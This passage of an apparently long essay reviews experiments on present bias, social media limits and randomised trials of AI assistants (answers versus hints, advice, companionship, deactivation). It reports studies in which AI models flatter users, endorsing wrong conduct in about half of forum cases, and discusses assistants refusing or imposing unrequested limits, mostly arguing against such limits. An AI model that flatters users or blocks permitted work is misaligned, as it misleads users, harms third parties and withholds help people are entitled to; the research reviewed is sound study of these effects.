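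Even gentle resistance would harm people in the second group. A student with a β of 1.11, one standard deviation above the mean, gives later harm too much weight and won't ask for solutions if the harm exceeds 9. The student already turns down some worthwhile help, and a reminder about the exam could lead them to turn down more.

A person's present bias in one area also doesn't reliably predict their bias in another. Augenblick and colleagues found almost no correlation between people's present bias for effort and for money. Cheung, Tymula and Wang found a moderate correlation between money and food among the Chinese students. Cerrone and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.77) between effort and money, but they derived both estimates from the same decisions about paid work, so a careless answer could have shifted both in the same direction. An assistant that noticed a user's impulsive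 spending would have little basis for concluding that the user also puts off work.

The same person can appear more or less patient about the same task depending on their state when they choose. Zhang (2021), in *Times Are Changing*, randomly varied the state in which people made decisions about work while keeping the delays the same. The inferred time preference differed by up to 44 percent between states, because people tended to assume their current feelings or knowledge would last. A user who writes to an assistant only when exhausted could therefore look more impatient than they are.

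Past behaviour helps somewhat in predicting whether someone will cut back on a plan. Augenblick and colleagues had participants repeat their scheduling decisions three weeks later. Participants who had cut back when the day came in a particular decision did so again in the matching decision 35 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent if they had not cut back the first time. An observer who predicted that a participant would cut back again would therefore have been wrong about two times in three.

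## Field experiments on social media use

Social media use is a better test of self-control in daily life than laboratory tasks such as transcribing Greek letters, which take minutes and matter little to the people who do them. People use social media for hours, and many say they would rather use it less. The most detailed evidence comes from the smartphone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, which also produced the estimates of temptation and habit in the section on models.

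### Paying people to use their phones less

In spring 2020, Allcott and colleagues recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not reveal the study's subject. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, so its results for "social media" include ordinary web browsing. At the start, the 1,933 people in the main analysis spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these apps.

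A random quarter of participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks, up to $150. They used the six apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a drop of 39 percent. The difference was 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day in the three weeks after that. This lasting reduction is evidence of habit formation.

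### Letting people set their own limits

Separately, a random 60 percent of participants could set daily time limits for each app on their phone. Changes to the limits took effect the next day, and an app closed when its time ran out. Most of these participants could then ask for more time, though many had to wait between 2 and 20 minutes for it. One group could not extend their limits.

Participants earned nothing for setting a limit, but 89 percent set at least one that would have reduced their earlier use. In the last three weeks of the experiment, after the surveys had ended, 78 percent still had such a limit. Access to the limits reduced use of the six apps by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks.

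Participants would have cut their use by 53 minutes a day if they had kept strictly to the limits, but they often asked for more time, and their use fell by 22 minutes. They spent about 12 of those 22 minutes on other phone apps, where they were less likely to have set limits, and by their own estimates another 4 on other devices. People who received the bonus did not switch to other apps in this way, and Allcott and colleagues do not explain the difference.

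On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks. About 58 percent would give up something, and a fifth more than $10. Hardly anyone in the Berkeley experiment would pay even $0.25 for commitment, but a few minutes of Tetris was a smaller and less familiar problem than phone use.

Participants without limits or a bonus underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent. They kept making this error even though the surveys had just reminded them of their recent use and offered a reward for accurate predictions. In the model, the error means they failed to foresee about a quarter of their temptation. They were much more aware of their problem than the people in Augenblick and Rabin's transcription experiment, perhaps because they had years of experience with their phones.

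Both the bonus and the limits reduced self-reported signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using the phone longer than intended. The bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. The limits raised it by 0.04, which could be due to chance. Most of the improvement was in concentration. Neither intervention clearly affected happiness, anxiety or depression.

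### How 22 minutes a day becomes 31 percent of use

Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would spend 48 fewer minutes a day on the six apps, a 31 percent reduction, if they had no self-control problems. The limits reduced use by much less, so the rest of the estimated reduction comes from the model.

The calculation starts with the first three weeks of the limits, when use fell by 24 minutes a day. Allcott and colleagues assume that the limits removed all temptation, so they treat this drop as the whole direct effect of self-control problems. They then add the effect of habit, which they estimate from how slowly the bonus group's use recovered. In their model, habit roughly doubles the effect, to 48 minutes a day.

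The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions, most of them from the appendix by Allcott and colleagues.

| Assumption | Use due to self-control problems, minutes a day | Share of use |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 48 | 31% |
| Direct effect only, before habits adjust | 24 | 16% |
| Sample reweighted to resemble US adults more closely | 52 | 33% |
| Users foresee that they will switch to other devices | 57 | 38% |
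| Temptation inferred from how much people valued the bonus | 71 | 46% |
| Limits remove only 38.5% of temptation, which is inferred from the drop in use | 123 | 80% |
| Limits remove only 38.5% of temptation, which is inferred from what people would pay for limits | 43 | 28% |

The 38.5 percent comes from a survey question. After three weeks with limits, people said they would ideally have used their phones 9.5 percent less than they did, compared with 15 percent less for those without limits. This suggests that the limits closed only part of the gap between actual and ideal use, in which case the direct effect of temptation is larger than 24 minutes.

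The effect of habit is less certain, because the reduction shrank to 19 minutes a day by the final week, but under the model it should have grown to about 41. Participants' answers are also closer to the direct effect than to the main estimate. At the start, they wanted to cut their overall phone use by 19 percent on average, and 42 percent said they used their phones the right amount.

Self-control problems thus probably cause at least a sixth of use. A third is plausible, but that estimate depends on an effect of habit that did not appear within twelve weeks. Participants said they wanted to reduce their use by 19 percent, which is compatible with the estimates near the top of the table but makes the estimate of 80 percent hard to believe.

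### Why so much overuse costs so little

In a June 2026 policy brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from self-control problems at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year for all 254 million American social media users. They compare this with estimates that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to their American users, beyond anything users pay. Even the lowest of these estimates, for a single platform, is more than twice the loss from all six apps combined.

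The $4.62 is the triangle formula's 22 cents a day, added up over three weeks. The formula's temptation of $1.09 an hour comes from the bonus. A bonus of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day, so a reduction of 24 minutes corresponds to about $1.09 an hour.

Cutting a large share of use can cause such a small loss because people value the surplus minutes least. Participants gave up 39 percent of their use for $2.50 an hour, so they must have valued that time at less than that. Someone who scrolls for half an hour too long every day may still greatly value the first ten minutes, when they read messages from their family, and be much better off with the app than without it.

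The $4.62 estimate depends more on the assumptions than the 31 percent estimate does, because the loss grows with the square of the temptation. If the limits removed only 38.5 percent of temptation, the loss would be nearly seven times as large, at about $31 over three weeks. But people who lost that much should have been willing to pay far more than $4.20 for the limits, unless they were largely unaware of the problem. The 22 cents a day also leaves out the extra use that comes from habit. Applying the same loss per minute to all 48 minutes would raise the three-week loss to about $9.

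This last calculation is rough. Allcott and colleagues note that after a longer period of using social media less, people might have more peace of mind or miss contact with friends.

### Differences between users

Individual effects differ widely from the average. In the brief by Allcott and colleagues, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

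The differences in loss are even larger. Suppose two users differ only in how tempted they are. The calculation that gives a loss of $4.62 for the average user gives about 20 cents over three weeks for someone with 10 minutes of overuse a day, and about $20 for someone with 100 minutes. If a reminder causes each of them irritation equivalent to losing 50 cents over that time, it could help the second user considerably but would leave the first worse off even if it eliminated the overuse. The $4.62 figure is also too low as an average, because the calculation treats everyone as equally tempted, which understates the losses of the heaviest overusers.

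These individual figures are based on how strict a limit each participant chose. A person who set no limits therefore appears to have almost no problem, although a completely naive user would set none either. Some of the 22 percent may be people who overuse social media without knowing it.

The limits and the bonus helped most among people who seemed to need them. Survey answers improved two to three times as much among participants who started with above-average interest in restricting their use, and among those who started with above-average signs of addiction. Differences in actual screen time followed the same pattern but were less clear. The drink labels, by contrast, had more effect on less biased people. One likely reason is that phone users chose their own limits, while the drink labels were the same for everyone. However, people who report many problems also have more room to report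 an improvement.

### Giving up a platform altogether

Other experiments removed access completely. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists had people deactivate their Facebook accounts for four weeks. This reduced their Facebook use by 60 minutes a day and raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, the same as the bonus did. They describe this effect as roughly 25 to 40 percent as large as that of psychological interventions such as self-help and individual therapy. Allcott and colleagues also report a later experiment in which five additional weeks without Facebook or Instagram raised a related index by about 0.05 standard deviations.

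Deactivation takes away the valuable minutes on Facebook as well as the surplus ones, so it resembles a refusal more than a reminder. People felt slightly better after deactivating, even though the estimates in billions of dollars suggest that they value Facebook highly. They may overestimate what Facebook does for them, or well-being surveys may miss some of what they value, such as news of friends.

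A third explanation involves other users. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), by Bursztyn, Handel and two co-authors, examines people who use a platform but would prefer that it did not exist. As Allcott and colleagues summarise it, users seem to benefit when considered individually, but the overall effect is negative once researchers count the harm to non-users. Someone who leaves alone misses out on what their friends are doing, but would miss less if everyone left.

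A commitment device would not help such a user, because the harm is an externality and only a change that affects many users at once can remove it. Wait Until 8th, an American campaign, asks parents to delay giving their children smartphones until at least the end of eighth grade. Each pledge takes effect only when ten families in the same grade and school have signed.

Internalities and externalities can also reinforce each other. A person who posts more than they intended gives friends more reason to check the app, which strengthens the friends' own habits. The model behind the 31 percent estimate does not include this effect.

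### What carries over to AI assistants

Extra time on a feed mostly replaces other leisure, but people also use assistants for work, and time spent does not measure the harm of a request like the student's. The 31 percent and the $4.62 therefore don't apply to assistants in general. The reasoning behind them fits best when someone chats with an assistant for company or amusement and stays longer than they meant to. That person, like the social media user, may spend considerable extra time and lose little by it.

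Participants wanted to restrict only some apps. They most wanted to use Facebook less, and they also wanted to cut down on games and video. On average they were content with the time they spent on email, news and maps. Web browsers, which people use for both work and amusement, had the strictest limits after Facebook. Assistants have similarly mixed uses, so limits on particular uses would make more sense than a daily limit on total time. A total limit could stop a user in the middle of a job application because they had spent the afternoon inventing stories.

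Assistants also create fewer ties between users than social networks do, so a person who stops using an assistant does not lose touch with friends. But a collective trap could arise where people compete. If a teacher grades on a curve, for example, each student may want finished solutions from an assistant because the others have them, even if they would all prefer that nobody had them. An assistant that refused only one student would put that student at a disadvantage, but a rule for the whole class could help.

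The experiment's sample and timing limit what it can show, even about social media. More than three million people saw the advertisements, and fewer than 2,000 finished the study. Two-thirds of those who finished had a college degree, compared with 30 percent of American adults, and their average age was 34. The study also took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when 88 percent said they were using their phones more than before. Short-video feeds have since become far more common. The brief by Allcott and colleagues suggests that self-control problems may be greater among people under 18, whom the experiment excluded.

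The lawsuits over social media centre on younger users. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman, K.G.M., who said she had become addicted as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused a new trial in June, and by mid-July both companies had appealed, as ABC News reported in *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The verdict concerns harm to one young user and does not show how much adults overuse these services.

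The most useful result for assistants may be that many people set limits when they had help. Before the experiment, only 5 percent of the people surveyed used an app to restrict their phone use. The surveys then asked participants how much time they would ideally spend on each app and encouraged them to set matching limits. Allcott and colleagues expect the limits would have had less effect without this guidance. An assistant could ask similar questions during setup, such as whether the user wants hints before solutions, and offer to let them change their answer starting the next day.

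That would still be help with limits that users choose, and the experiment does not support an assistant imposing its own. Even under limits they set themselves, participants shifted about half of the saved time to other apps. Users who had never agreed to a limit would have more reason to switch to another assistant.

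## Randomised trials of AI assistants

Randomised trials of AI assistants can measure delayed harms that the social media experiments did not, such as a student doing worse on an exam two weeks after an assistant gave them finished solutions. Researchers randomly give some people an assistant and others none or a different version, then test or question everyone.

A later harm is an internality only if the person neglected it when choosing, for example through present bias or misperception. The trials so far measure later harms much better than they measure whether people neglected them.

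### Practising with an assistant that gives answers

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, studied what happens when people practise with an assistant and then work without it. They ran three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, from single additions to three-step calculations. One group had a chatbot running GPT-5 beside the problems. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the chatbot, and both groups did three more problems unaided. The instructions had said the chatbot would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones.

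The second experiment repeated the first with better controls, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The table gives the results for the final three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed (AI, control) | Solved unaided (AI, control) | Skipped (AI, control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 185, 120 | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 308, 277 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% |
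| Reading comprehension | 85, 83 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% |

The gap of 17 percentage points in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, to leave out anyone who could not do fractions at all. But such people in the AI group could pass by copying. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The exclusions therefore removed the weakest members of the control group but not those of the AI group.

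In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues decided whom to exclude using a short test that everyone took without help at the start. The two groups then lost similar shares, about 12 and 13 percent. The control group also had a panel of worked examples beside the problems, which disappeared at the same time as the AI group's chatbot. With these changes the gap fell to 6 points, or about one more failure for every six people. People in the AI group still skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could be due to chance. The difference in skipping was clearer in the reading experiment, where Liu and colleagues also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip.

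After the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly used the chatbot to get answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems. The 27 percent who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, almost the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so this difference doesn't prove that answers do harm and hints do not. The 12 percent who said they had ignored it solved 89 percent, far more than the control group, although both had practised without AI. Evidently the people who ignored it were better at fractions or more determined.

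A rough calculation avoids some of this difficulty. If having the chatbot harmed only the 61% of the group who took answers from it, the average loss of 6 points across the whole group implies an average loss of about 10 points for them (6 divided by 0.61). They trailed the control group by 12 points, so taking answers may have caused most of their shortfall.

Participants who copied answers from the chatbot were not necessarily making a mistake. Their pay did not depend on correct answers, they had no exam to prepare for, and the instructions encouraged them to use the chatbot. For someone in that position, copying an answer saves effort and sacrifices nothing they care about. Skipping a problem carried no penalty either. Liu and colleagues therefore treat skipping as a pure measure of persistence, but the lack of a penalty also gave people little reason to persist. The experiments identify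 a harm that could become an internality for a student with an exam ahead, but they are not evidence of present bias, misperception or an externality.

Liu and colleagues suggest two ways an assistant might weaken persistence. Help that arrives in seconds may change how long people expect a task to take, which makes working alone feel harder. People who rarely work alone may also fail to learn what they are capable of. If the first explanation is right, each use would make the next more attractive, as in the models of habit formation. But Liu and colleagues did not test either explanation, and they measured performance only minutes after removing the chatbot. A simpler possibility is that the control group had more practice, and one of the three final fraction problems repeated a problem from the practice set.

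### Answers and hints in real mathematics classes

School students have more reason to learn than paid volunteers do. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. During practice sessions, some students used GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and others used GPT Tutor, which gave hints rather than direct answers. A third group had only traditional resources such as the textbook, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the researchers' business school.

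According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the sessions covered about 15 percent of the mathematics curriculum in three grades. Students with GPT Base did 48 percent better during practice than students without AI, and those with GPT Tutor did 127 percent better. When students later worked without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than the group that had practised without it. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed this loss.

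This is stronger evidence for hints than the fraction experiments, because the researchers assigned students to the versions. However, GPT Tutor also had input from teachers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of withholding answers. GPT Base's mistakes may also have mattered. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, students copied its flawed answers without fully understanding the material. An assistant that always gets school mathematics right might do less harm, because correct solutions are better to study, or more harm, because students would have even less reason to check them.

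PsyPost also reports that students' beliefs about how much they had learned did not match their performance. This suggests misperception, which fits the earlier calculation that a user who knows about a serious harm and still asks must have a very low β. But students can both misjudge their learning and be present-biased, and the researchers did not ask them in advance which version they would want during practice.

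Whatever the mechanism, the trial supports the earlier suggestion that a tutoring product should give hints first.

### When access helped students learn

An assistant had the opposite effect at Middlebury College in the United States. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write a 500-word essay on their topic. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. Everyone then took a five-question test, and about a week later took another test and wrote another essay, all without AI.

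Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Only 68 percent of the students allowed to use AI did so, so if access made no difference to the rest, those who used it gained about 10 points on the first test. The estimated loss for people who copied answers to fraction problems was also about 10 points.

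One likely reason for the difference is that the assistants took over different kinds of work. Among the Middlebury students with access, 57 percent asked AI to explain concepts and 31 percent asked it to draft text. As a group, students with access spent 12 percent less time writing and 10 percent more time reading and searching for information. The test covered facts and concepts, so AI mostly relieved them of work that the test did not measure. In the fraction experiments, by contrast, the chatbot did exactly the calculations that participants later had to do alone.

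The students also had a reason to learn. Contractor and Reyes explain in their March draft that each correct answer earned a ticket in a lottery with thirty $100 prizes. Participants in the fraction experiments were paid the same however much they learned. But the Turkish students did worse in their own mathematics classes, so a lack of incentives is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Contractor and Reyes used the students' ChatGPT conversations to classify 49 percent of AI users as working with the assistant and 32 percent as having it do the work for them. The first group still had higher test scores a week later and tended to write better essays unaided. The second group wrote better essays while they had AI but lost that advantage when they had to write alone. These students also chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one between people who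 asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

The trial was small, took place at one selective college, and used short tests. Some students with access broke the rules during the first test, although Contractor and Reyes attribute at most a modest share of the gain to this. Their estimate of the effect after a week fell from about 110 percent of the immediate effect in the March draft to 76 percent in the July version. Stronger students tended to gain more, so access could widen differences between students.

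This trial found no internality on average, and an assistant that had refused to help would have lowered the students' scores. The result suggests that the kind of help matters more than the amount. An assistant can distinguish a request to explain carbon capture from a request to write the essay, but it cannot read a student's β from the message. The kind of request is still imperfect evidence. Contractor and Reyes warned in March that success on one task does not mean that AI improves learning overall, since students may use it to avoid effort in many others.

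### Mistaken beliefs about what AI saves

Students had a fairly realistic view of these effects. When Contractor and Reyes asked how much AI had changed their test scores, students who had been allowed to use it gave estimates close to the measured effect, while those who had not been allowed to use it overestimated how much it would have helped them. Most students could also name a way AI helps learning and a way it harms it.

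People were much less accurate about trivial tasks. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with 2,691 people and 24 tasks that took less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. In one study, some participants estimated how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, while others did the tasks either with or without one. On average, people expected AI to save 55.7 seconds. It saved 7.5 seconds, a saving that could be due to chance. On the easier tasks, AI made people 10 seconds slower, partly because they had to write a prompt.

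This is a clear case of misperception, but using AI was not necessarily foolish. People assigned to use AI rated their mental effort at 1.74 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.36 for those who worked alone. That reduction was smaller than they had expected, but someone might still reasonably give up ten seconds to avoid thinking about arithmetic.

Yu and colleagues also compared how often people expected to use AI with how often people actually used it. One group said whether they would prefer to do each task alone or with AI, and chose AI 33 percent of the time. Another group did the tasks with a chatbot available and used it 47 percent of the time. For the easier tasks, the figures were 20 and 38 percent.

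The mistaken belief about time does not obviously explain the gap between predicted and actual use. If both groups thought that AI would save them a minute, that belief should have raised both. People seem to prefer working alone until the task and the chatbot are both in front of them, which looks more like present bias. This result comes closer to showing present bias than any other in these trials.

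Several other explanations remain. Yu and colleagues had different people predict and act, because people who have just stated a preference may act on it to appear consistent. The results therefore don't show how many people would have reversed their own choice. Those asked to predict may also have said they would work alone because it sounded more respectable, and those given the task may have seen the chatbot researchers placed next to it as an invitation to use it.

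In the third study, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with AI or alone, and then let them choose whether to use AI for later tasks. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5 percent of the later tasks, compared with 27.7 percent for the others. They were also more inclined to believe that AI was faster. Using AI therefore made people use it more without correcting their beliefs, at least within one session. This could be the start of a habit, or participants may have just continued what the researchers first asked them to do.

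The error wasted about ten seconds per easy task. A reminder that takes ten seconds to read would double the loss for everyone who ignored it. Teaching users a fact once, such as that short sums are quicker to do alone, would be a better remedy than having the assistant question each request.

### Flattery and the other person in a conflict

Sycophancy can do harm in a single conversation, and much of that harm may fall on someone other than the user. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed users' actions. One set of cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Where the forum had decided that the writer was at fault, the models told the writer otherwise in 51 percent of cases.

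Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict of this kind and read either a reply that endorsed their behaviour or one that agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight rounds. One version of the assistant affirmed users about as often as commercial models do, and the other did not.

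People who discussed a real conflict with the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who used the other version. They were also half a point, or 10 percent, less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects in the imagined conflicts were two to three times as large. In both experiments, participants still rated the sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues published the work in *Science* in March 2026, reporting three experiments with 2,405 people and reaching the same conclusion.

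These preferences give developers a reason to produce flattery, whether they train on ratings or just want people to come back. They aren't evidence that the participants lacked self-control, because people who believe a flattering reply will think it is a good one. The mechanism is misperception caused by the assistant. An exploratory analysis suggests that the assistant causes it by omission, since the sycophantic assistant was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or how that person might see it.

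Flattery may harm the user, who could lose a friend, but it also harms the friend who never gets an apology, which is an externality. In the student's midnight request, most of the harm is the student's own. A user who asks for an assistant that always takes their side can accept the risk to themselves, but not on behalf of the people they quarrel with. Withholding flattery can therefore be justified regardless of the user's β or whether the user agreed to it.

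Cheng and colleagues measured only what people intended to do straight after one conversation, not whether anyone apologised. Forum readers had judged the participant's character to be in the wrong in the imagined conflicts, but nobody established who was at fault in the real ones, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also compared the two assistants only with each other, so part of the difference could come from the critical version making people doubt themselves too much.

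### Companions that people like less and miss more

A single conversation cannot show how an assistant's appeal changes over time. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation, at the start of the month.

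Kirk and colleagues made five versions of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, that differed in warmth. They varied the warmth with a steering vector, a pattern added to or subtracted from a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The coldest version was formal and avoided any personal relationship with the user, while the warmest joked, claimed to have emotions and confided in the user. They randomly assigned each participant to one version, and to discussing either personal matters or British politics.

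In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grew to like the others. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. Developers who train a model on ratings from first conversations would therefore overestimate the lasting appeal of relationship-seeking behaviour nearly threefold.

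Attachment, by contrast, increased. People with relationship-seeking versions reported about 6 points more sadness on average when conversations ended, and the difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. At the end, 44 percent of all participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their model, and they were twice as likely to do so as people who had talked to it only once. Warmth had the strongest effects at a moderate level, close to that of a typical model released in 2025.

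Using a warmer model for a month did not measurably change people's emotional health or their social health, which covered loneliness and social connection. The estimate for emotional health is precise enough to rule out an effect larger than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics, a difference that would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 48th percentile.

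This trial is good evidence of habit formation but weaker evidence of an internality. People may foresee a habit and accept it, and Kirk and colleagues did not ask participants at the start how attached they expected to become. The researchers also fixed how often people talked to the model, so nobody could show a self-control problem by using it more than planned. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model, and sadness at losing it does not show that using it was a mistake.

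Kirk and colleagues classified 23 percent of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that they wanted the model more over time while liking it less. There was one extra case for every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking model rather than a relationship-avoiding one, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Most of the people in the group would therefore probably have shown the same pattern with a colder model. When people had both a warm model and personal conversations, the combination that companion apps offer, there was one extra case for every 11 people.

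Developers could respond to the decline in appeal without deciding whether a user's earlier or later self is right. They could collect ratings after several weeks as well as after the first conversation. The later ratings would still measure immediate satisfaction, but they would favour a plainer assistant than first impressions do.

Users' preferences are harder to interpret when an assistant has helped form them. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and said before and after whether they would take personal problems to an AI or to a person. The paper reports that the support shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. This supports the earlier doubt that users' later approval proves an assistant served them well.

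*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, a well-being app. For six weeks, 486 students at three American institutions either had the app or waited for it, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025). Students with the app reported more positive feelings, but no fewer negative ones. Those on the waiting list had no other activity, so some of the benefit could come from taking part in anything at all. Still, the result is a reason not to discourage emotional conversations with AI in general.

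### Advice that people follow without lasting benefit

People also commonly use AI assistants for personal advice about health, work and relationships. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a personal issue and received advice, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the people who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the control group, who had also received some suggestions. More than 60 percent reported following the advice even when the stakes were high.

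Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. This is almost the reverse of a temptation, which would feel good at first and do harm later. Luettgau and colleagues found no sign of later harm, and symptoms of depression or anxiety worsened about equally often in every group. The trial therefore supports none of the three mechanisms.

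The trial also doesn't show that the advice was worthless. The control group had a friendly conversation with an AI too, and no group went without one, so both kinds of conversation could have helped or harmed people equally. A general measure of well-being may also miss the value of a good answer about a pension or a rash. The researchers studied a single session and filtered out potentially harmful replies, so the results don't apply to someone in a crisis who talks to an assistant for hours each day.

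The earlier calculation for reminders assumed at first that users with a good reason to ask would ignore them. The high rate of following advice casts doubt on that assumption. If most people act on what an assistant suggests, an assistant that resists engagement could do real harm by mistakenly advising them to stop working or go to bed, even though they are free to ignore the advice.

Luettgau and colleagues relied on what participants reported, so it is uncertain how much of the advice people actually follow. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide on a donation of real money after talking to an AI adviser, talking to a human adviser or receiving no advice. Participants judged the AI to be more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic, but donations did not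 differ between the groups. People may be more open to advice about their own problems than about charity, but the result suggests that trust and reported compliance should not be treated as evidence of influence.

### Two weeks without an assistant

The trials discussed so far either changed what an assistant did or gave people one for a short time. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that instead took assistants away from 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States. Half gave up AI assistants for two weeks and half for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the researchers checked for messages participants sent from other devices.

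The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and the difference was still present two weeks after the experiment ended. They also saw more people in person, and the time they spent working did not change detectably. The effect on loneliness is surprising because 84 percent of participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, not for company. Some explained that they had asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues instead of using ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues found no effect on mood or on a broader measure of well-being.

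About 26 percent of the one-day group did not finish the final survey, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this, but the people who left may have differed in ways the adjustment did not capture. Participants also knew how long they were giving up AI, and may have made a point of seeing friends. All of them had been willing to do without AI for $40 a week, so the results may not apply to people who depend on it more.

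Lost company could be an internality that users misperceive, because no single question to a chatbot feels like a missed conversation. But the trial's main results do not include people's forecasts of how they would feel without AI, so they are not evidence that people were wrong. There may also be externalities in both directions, since an uncle may enjoy being asked for a recipe but a colleague may resent repeated interruptions.

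Participants' later behaviour is also ambiguous. The two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group did, but the difference was not statistically significant among those who shared their ChatGPT records. If people felt less lonely without AI and still returned to their old habits, present bias could be the reason, but they could equally have decided that the help was worth being slightly lonelier.

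The trial does not justify making an assistant refuse ordinary requests. It took away the valuable uses too, as deactivating Facebook does, and Zhao and colleagues call complete abstention impractical. They recommend assistants that actively support contact with other people. An assistant could easily do this by mentioning that a colleague may know the answer, though the experiment did not test such suggestions.

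### The missing test of present bias

No published trial appears to have asked people in advance how they want an AI assistant to behave later, and then compared their answers with what they choose at the time. No published trial appears to have offered people a commitment device for using an assistant, either. Without such a trial, researchers can show that some uses of AI have harmful effects later, but not how often users give in to something they had planned to avoid.

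The closest work concerns technology other than AI assistants. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes commitment devices for social media and video, and the usual difficulty that people tolerate weak limits but easily get around them.

Technical AI research has paid little attention to these problems. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched about 18,000 articles from leading AI conferences in 2025 by keyword and found only 10 on threats to users' thinking or mental health. Two of these concerned addiction and none concerned the loss of skills. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it will have missed some work, and it excluded the economics and psychology journals where a trial of present bias would be more likely to appear.

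Researchers could adapt the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues in which people scheduled transcription and Tetris tasks. On Sunday, students would choose whether the assistant should give a hint or a full solution for each of ten problems on Thursday, and on Thursday they would choose again. Before the first choice, a random half would learn how much practising with answers had harmed students in earlier trials. If the informed students chose more hints on Sunday than the others because of this information, the others had misjudged the harm. If informed students still switched from hints to solutions on Thursday, present bias would be a likely reason, provided that the researchers also asked what had changed since Sunday.

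A computer could then apply Sunday's choices to some students and Thursday's to others. An exam a week later would show how many marks students lost under each set of choices, and a question about the evening itself would show what they gained.

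## Experiments with reminders, limits and pushback

The earlier calculations assumed that a reminder leads a quarter of mistaken users to drop their request. Whether a reminder is worth sending depends heavily on that share. Researchers have tested how people respond to interventions ranging from a different recommendation to a time limit on an app, mostly on phones and websites and only occasionally with AI assistants.

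### Recommending what people wish they wanted

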